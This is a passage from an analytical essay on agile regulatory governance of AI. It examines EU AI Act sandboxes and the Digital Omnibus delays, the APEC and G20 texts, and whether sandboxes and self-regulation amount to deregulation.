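Under the Act, every member state must provide a sandbox, but companies can choose whether to enter one. A company first agrees on a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. Ahern contrasts this with sandboxes in finance, some of which relax rules that suit new products badly. The EU wrote the AI Act for AI and included sandboxes to help companies comply with it, so the authority cannot waive the Act's requirements.

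Participants in a sandbox get limited legal benefits. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that a company avoids administrative fines for breaches during the test as long as it follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It can also use its sandbox documentation as evidence of compliance. Market surveillance authorities must take the sandbox's final report into account, but they do not have to presume that the system complies. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards does get that presumption, which makes the sandbox less attractive to some companies.

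Participants also remain liable for damage to third parties. Critics say this could deter developers, but without this rule the damage from a failure would be borne by the people on whom the system is tested, who have the least control over the test.

The EU AI Act also lets companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, as Ruschemeier (2025) notes in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*. She cites an analysis by Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes, who find that these trials do little for regulators' learning and serve more as a last step before launch. A company in a hurry may therefore skip the sandbox, where the authorities would learn most. Sandboxes also give regulators a formal way to share what they learn, because national authorities must report each year to the EU's AI Office on results, incidents and lessons.

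Member states have been slow to set up sandboxes. In a December 2025 overview, Ruschemeier reported that Spain had established one, while most member states had not announced a plan. According to The Regulatory Review, only one of the 27 had a sandbox in operation in May 2026. Ahern expects sandboxes to require a lot of staff time and expertise. She also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies seek out the national authority whose reading of the Act suits them best.

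The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave everyone more time. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. The package has been in force since 27 July 2026 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Member states provide a sandbox | August 2026 | August 2027 |
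| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original timetable, the sandboxes were due on the same day as the first of the high-risk duties they were supposed to prepare companies for. The new timetable makes them due about four months before those duties begin. If a test takes six months, which Perset and colleagues consider typical, a state that opens its sandbox on the deadline will still be guiding its first participants when the duties begin.

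The postponement revises the rules, but not quite in the way agile governance calls for, because the EU had seen no results from the high-risk duties, which had yet to apply. It delayed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed to start the duties once the necessary standards and guidance were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. The legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but will apply even if the standards are not ready. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox, which could help companies in countries that are slow to open their own.

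### APEC and the G20

The vocabulary has also spread to intergovernmental forums that cannot legislate. In January 2026, Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, published a non-binding guide for regulators, the *Implementation Toolkit on Adopting Agile Regulatory Governance to Foster Innovation*. Its three core principles are that regulation should be anticipatory, iterative and focused on outcomes. The toolkit covers innovation in general and includes a self-assessment scorecard and guides to horizon scanning, sandboxes and performance indicators.

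Malaysia led the APEC project, with Indonesia, New Zealand, Thailand and the United States as co-sponsors. The project's proposal, *Adopting Agile Regulatory Governance to Foster Innovation*, is the clearest sign that its ideas came from the OECD. It describes a scorecard that compares a government's approach with "the Recommendation", without saying whose, and the planned chapters of its background paper follow the four operative parts of the OECD text in order. The *Project Report on Adopting Agile Regulatory Governance to Foster Innovation* (2026) draws on a survey of APEC economies and identifies gaps in foresight, coordination and the review of existing rules. The proposal suggests judging the project's impact by how many economies adopt the toolkit, which would show how popular it is with officials but not how it affects regulation.

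The G20 has moved further from the OECD's wording. In 2021 it worked with the OECD on a report about agile regulatory governance. On 2 September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina, its innovation ministers endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which mention neither the OECD nor the Forum. The principles support sandboxes, supervised exemptions, outcome-oriented standards and the revision of rules that no longer fit the technology. Under them, governments should also use existing sector rules where they can, limit new regulation to gaps in those rules, and consider the disadvantages of delaying a technology's adoption. The principles never mention AI, but the ministers' statement introducing them discusses it at length.

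Jiji Press's *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reported that G20 ministers had urged countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder innovation. The ministers' official statement is milder. It says that outdated or inflexible regulation can restrict innovation, and it leaves each member to develop its own policies. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported that a White House official had said before the meeting that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The ministers' statement contains no commitment to avoid creating them.

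## Is agile governance deregulation under another name?

Deregulation is a lasting reduction in what the law requires of firms or in the state's ability to enforce it. By this definition, a government that has never written a rule for AI has not deregulated, even if the public would be safer with one. The accusation that agile governance is deregulation can mean that the World Economic Forum and the OECD wrote their texts to reduce regulation, or that the texts are balanced but governments and firms use them to reduce it. It can also mean that the texts are so loose that they fit any policy, so the public learns nothing about what a government will do when it cites them.

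The most detailed criticism concerns regulatory sandboxes in finance. Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, argue that the UK's sandbox makes financial technology look safer than it is. The law professor Hilary Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviews ten years of such schemes and warns governments against rushing to copy them for AI. Extended to agile governance as a whole, objections like theirs form an argument with four premises:

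1. The stated purpose of agile governance is innovation, so public protection comes second.
2. The techniques that relax duties are easy to adopt, while most of the safeguards are only advice.
3. Governments adopt the techniques and skip the safeguards.
4. Frequent consultation favours firms that can pay staff to attend.

If all four are true, agile governance could weaken protection without anyone intending it.

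### What the texts aim at

Even the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a sympathetic reader, took the OECD's Recommendation mainly as a call for regulators to remove obstacles for innovators. The wording partly supports this reading. The four operative parts refer to innovation or innovators eight times and to public protection once, although several of the eight references are neutral. In the Practical Guidance, the OECD asks officials who review existing rules to look for obstacles to investment in innovation. It does not ask them in that passage to look for missing protections, though its advice on foresight covers both benefits and harms.

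An emphasis on innovation is not the same as an intention to deregulate. The one reference to public protection lists it as an aim of enforcement, alongside compliance and help for innovators. The OECD also tells businesses to keep demonstrating fair and ethical behaviour to avoid "a reversion to a more stringent regulatory regime". An organisation that wanted to reduce regulation permanently would be unlikely to propose stricter rules in response to misconduct. The texts treat innovation as the goal and protection as a limit on how governments pursue it, and they leave each government to decide what to do when the two conflict.

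The complaint about looseness is harder to answer. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, which welcomed the Recommendation, found no entirely new concepts in it. Japan's guidelines without penalties and the EU's law with bans both use techniques that the OECD recommends. The Recommendation excludes some policies, such as a voluntary code whose results the government cannot monitor. But it excludes so few that a government's commitment to "agile" regulation reveals little until the government says which duties will be legally binding and who will check compliance.

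### Optional safeguards

The OECD recommends some safeguards more strongly than others. In the Practical Guidance, it says governments "should" consider credible sanctions and regular reviews when they rely on voluntary codes. It also says exemptions from the law should be time-limited and address a clear regulatory gap. But it lists fair selection of firms, protection for citizens and measures against regulatory capture only as priorities that governments "could" consider when granting them. The advice is therefore weaker for exemptions than for voluntary codes, even though an exemption suspends a duty that already protects someone.

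The Recommendation attaches a monitoring condition to non-binding approaches and places experiments under regulatory supervision. The whole Recommendation is non-binding, so its techniques are no more compulsory than its safeguards.

Firms that would benefit from an exemption have a reason to press for it, and the regulator can grant it in a single decision. Safeguards such as performance indicators and independent reviews cost public money every year, and their benefits are spread across people who may never hear of them. A government can therefore adopt the techniques of agile governance without the safeguards just by responding to the requests it receives.

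### Do governments check their rules?

The best figures on this come from the OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2025* and its opening chapter, *Strengthening regulatory quality for people, the planet and prosperity*. The underlying survey covers practices in the 38 member countries and the European Union at the start of 2024.

| Practice | Share of OECD members |
|---|---|
| Systematically assess a rule's likely effects before adopting it | Over 80% |
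| Systematically require an evaluation after adoption | Under one-third |
| Require indicators of progress towards a rule's immediate goals | Under half |
| Require indicators of its contribution to long-term goals | About a quarter |
| Use data-driven methods to monitor the effects of laws | About one-third |
| Report an evaluation that led to a tangible improvement | Just under half |

Most governments still examine rules far more carefully before adopting them than afterwards, a habit that agile governance was supposed to end. The agile texts did not cause this, because the OECD had reported the same weakness in 2015 and 2018, before it adopted the Recommendation. The survey also covers regulation of every kind, so it doesn't show whether the countries that have adopted sandboxes and voluntary codes are the ones that neglect evaluation, as the critics would need to show.

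The figures are still a serious problem for agile governance, because flexible rules weaken more than prescriptive ones when governments fail to follow up. A prescriptive rule continues to require the same actions even if nobody reviews it, but an outcome-based rule requires very little if nobody can measure the outcome.

The OECD has examined 14 proposals for regulating AI from OECD and G20 economies. Most combined prescriptive rules for high-risk systems with principles, self-regulation or voluntary schemes for the rest. Enforcement relied on both public and private bodies, and the OECD saw the proposals converging on self-regulation, including firms' internal risk management. Many proposals recognised that later evaluation was important, but the OECD said their use and impact in practice still needed to be studied.

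The Recommendation's five-year review, due by October 2026, could provide more direct evidence, because the OECD told its Regulatory Policy Committee to cover how governments had implemented the Recommendation as well as its relevance. Comparing the techniques each government adopted with the safeguards it put in place would test the critics' claim. However, the review clause does not specifically require that comparison or any measure of how the public has fared, or require the committee to publish its report.

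### The record of financial sandboxes

The World Economic Forum acknowledged in its 2020 toolkit that the evidence for its techniques was often too weak to recommend them. Ten months later, the OECD Council recommended several of them. Researchers have since studied financial sandboxes more than most of the other techniques, but little of this research measures how sandboxes affect the public.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the scheme that many other regulators have copied. As Brown and Piroska describe it, the FCA exempts a firm from selected requirements, such as holding a full licence, while the firm tests a product. The FCA limits how many customers can take part. They must be financially sophisticated or give informed consent, and the firm must compensate them for losses. After a few months to a year, the firm reports on the test. The FCA and the firm then decide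 together whether the firm can offer the product more widely, and on what terms.

Allen summarises a study by economists from the Bank for International Settlements, who examined how well firms in the UK sandbox raised capital, survived and obtained patents. They concluded that sandboxes help young firms raise money and innovate. One explanation is that the sandbox reduces uncertainty about regulation and gives investors better information, but the economists could not rule out that investors treat admission as a sign of the regulator's approval. They also cautioned that their results did not show a benefit to society overall, because they had not measured consumer welfare or financial stability.

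A stamp of approval is what Brown and Piroska have in mind when they accuse the FCA of "riskwashing", a term modelled on greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes a product when it makes the product seem less risky through activities that only superficially resemble a real effort to assess and reduce risk. They give three reasons for the charge:

- The sandbox makes products easier to market but cannot control risks to the financial system as a whole.
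- It operates with little transparency, which leaves room to present the risks favourably.
- The regulator helps to design the safeguards and then has to judge whether they are adequate.

The last reason is the most relevant to AI, because it would apply to any regulator that advises a developer closely and later rules on the same product. The study is limited, though. It covers one sandbox and relies on public documents and secondary sources, because the FCA's team declined to answer the researchers' detailed questions. It shows how riskwashing could happen, but does not compare the harm from products that went through the sandbox with the harm from products that did not.

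There is stronger evidence from Canada that temporary arrangements can become permanent. Allen cites research by the law professor Douglas Sarro, who found that provincial regulators kept using their sandbox tools to oversee cryptocurrency trading platforms long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after consumers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. If the sandbox terms were weaker than the ordinary rules, this would be deregulation in the full sense, without any legislature having voted to change the law.

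Sandboxes can also lead to new duties. Singapore's health ministry ran one for telemedicine from 2018 to 2021 and used what it learned to bring these services under a licensing scheme in 2023. The OECD chose this case as a success story, so it is weak evidence of how often sandboxes have this result.

Regulators may drop safeguards because sandboxes take more resources than they expected. Allen cites a 2019 report, prepared for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate on inclusive finance, in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. The report also found that regulators could resolve most of firms' legal questions without a live test. Buckley and colleagues (2020) argue that "innovation hubs", where regulators advise firms without exempting them from any rules, provide the benefits usually credited to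 sandboxes and avoid most of the drawbacks. If they are right, regulators could do without the exemption more easily than any other part of a sandbox.

International schemes have struggled to begin. In 2020, a network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round.

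Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, object for a different reason. They argue that loosening the rules for a few chosen firms may be unfair to competitors, who still have to follow the ordinary ones. A government could remove this unfairness by relaxing the rules for every firm, which would be deregulation, or by enforcing them against every firm, as a critic like Allen would prefer.

The record of financial sandboxes applies only partly to AI. In a fact sheet for the campaign group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) describes sandboxes as exempting firms from the legal risk of complying with certain rules and, in some cases, from civil liability. That description fits the United Kingdom's proposed AI Growth Lab, which would lift some rules temporarily, better than the EU's AI sandboxes, whose participants must comply with the AI Act and remain liable for damage. Allen's case against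 AI sandboxes rests partly on doubts, common in 2024, about whether generative AI would be useful at all. Those doubts have not held up well, but her criticisms of what regulators learn from sandboxes do not depend on them. Firms choose whether to apply, so regulators learn nothing about those that stay out because they already comply with the law or deny that it covers them.

### Who has time to take part

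Governments that practise agile governance ask people to comment on rules more often. If a government revises a rule every year instead of every five years, a consumer group has to prepare five responses where it once prepared one. A large firm can assign staff to the task permanently. In *Here are 4 tips for governing by design in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, published on the Forum's own website, Bason warned that policy labs, sandboxes and similar tools could make it harder for non-experts to take part, although their designers intended the opposite. He also complained that people had reduced sandboxes to places with no rules, and agile governance to something "fast and cheap".

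Both bodies call for wide participation. The Forum tells regulators to reach out to people whose views may be under-represented and to acknowledge the interests of future citizens. But its examples of under-represented groups are start-ups and small businesses. The OECD's Recommendation also names citizens.

The OECD finds that governments tend to choose whom they consult, which can exclude some of the people affected, and often consult after making the main decisions. Only 31% of people in its trust survey thought their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. These consultation practices predate agile methods, but they mean that revising rules frequently would mostly give more opportunities to those who already take part, unless groups that represent the public get money or staff.

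Sandboxes narrow participation further, because the regulator spends months working with a single firm. Allen calls the danger "cognitive capture", in which officials who get most of their information from an industry come to see problems as the industry does, especially when the technology is hard to understand. Brown and Piroska recommend giving more bodies the power to block decisions. That would make capture harder, but it would also slow down a regulator trying to tighten a rule.

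Research on corporate influence over AI rules supports only part of this argument. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, from lobbying to contentious readings of existing law. It found 249 instances in 100 news articles, and the most common justifications included the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. The study did not try to measure how much capture occurs. It also covered AI regulation in general, so it shows that companies try to influence the rules but not that agile methods make this easier. Companies also lobby over fixed rules, and the concessions they win may last longer because no review is scheduled.

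### The OECD's warning about self-regulation

In a report on science, technology and innovation policy published on 28 October 2025, the OECD itself warned that overseeing AI through voluntary codes of practice and self-regulation could harm the development of more heavily regulated technologies. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, the OECD was concerned that researchers and companies in strictly regulated fields such as synthetic biology are adopting AI, which is lightly regulated. The OECD recommended more agile oversight, more experiments such as sandboxes, and better ways to keep rules up to date.

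In its warning, the OECD offers agile governance as a remedy for self-regulation, so it does not regard the two as the same thing. But the harm it describes is to the development of other technologies, and its remedy includes sandboxes, whose benefits to the public remain unproven.

The OECD is also running a programme to simplify regulation. In May 2026 the Regulatory Policy Committee, which drafted the Recommendation, approved a report warning that excessive and fragmented rules can undermine competitiveness and investment. Digital Watch's *OECD calls for smarter regulation to boost competitiveness and innovation* notes that the report also says simplification should preserve public protections. Business at OECD, which represents companies, uses figures from the *Regulatory Policy Outlook* to press for simpler rules for business. A government can therefore use the same evidence of poor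 review to remove burdens or to strengthen protection, depending on what it tells its reviewers to look for.

### Four questions for Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Since the word "agile" does not settle whether a policy protects the public, it is more useful to ask what the policy contains.

| Question | Japan | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a binding duty remain? | Yes, in existing laws; the AI law has no fines for businesses | Yes, in existing laws; the AI principles do not bind firms | Yes, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |
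| Does anyone independent measure the outcome? | Firms evaluate themselves; the government can investigate infringements of rights | Sector regulators can, each within its own field | Providers must show that they comply; public authorities can check |
| Can the rule tighten as readily as it loosens? | Guidelines can; new penalties need legislation | New duties need legislation; the proposed AI Growth Lab could lift existing ones case by case | The same legislative procedure can do either |
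| Who takes part in revising it? | Ministries revise the guidelines; each firm revises its own goals | Government and regulators, after consultation | Parliament and the member states, on a proposal from the Commission |

Japan's AI law removed no existing duties, so Japan has not deregulated AI. But its approach is weak on measurement, because the government that can investigate firms is also responsible for promoting AI. If a firm sets its goals too low, no one outside it will necessarily notice.

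In the United Kingdom, independent regulators can enforce existing law, but harms that fall between their fields may go unmeasured. The larger concern is that rules may be easier to loosen than to tighten. Two governments have put off binding requirements for the most capable systems. If Parliament creates the powers for the AI Growth Lab, ministers or regulators could suspend a duty for a particular firm without a new law each time. The exemptions would be temporary, so the lab would become deregulation only if they outlasted the tests, as the special terms did in Canada. An automatic end date and an independent decision on any extension would guard against this.

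The European Union has the strongest binding duties of the three, at least on paper. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, while postponing its high-risk duties took about eight months. The comparison is rough because an amendment is a much smaller task than a new law. Legislators could also use the same procedure to add duties, but for rare and severe harms they would have to do so before an accident had shown the need.

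Guidance on how to meet the EU AI Act's duties can also become less demanding without any change to the duties themselves. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Birhane and colleagues cite reporting that successive drafts of the code, which industry helped to write, grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional.
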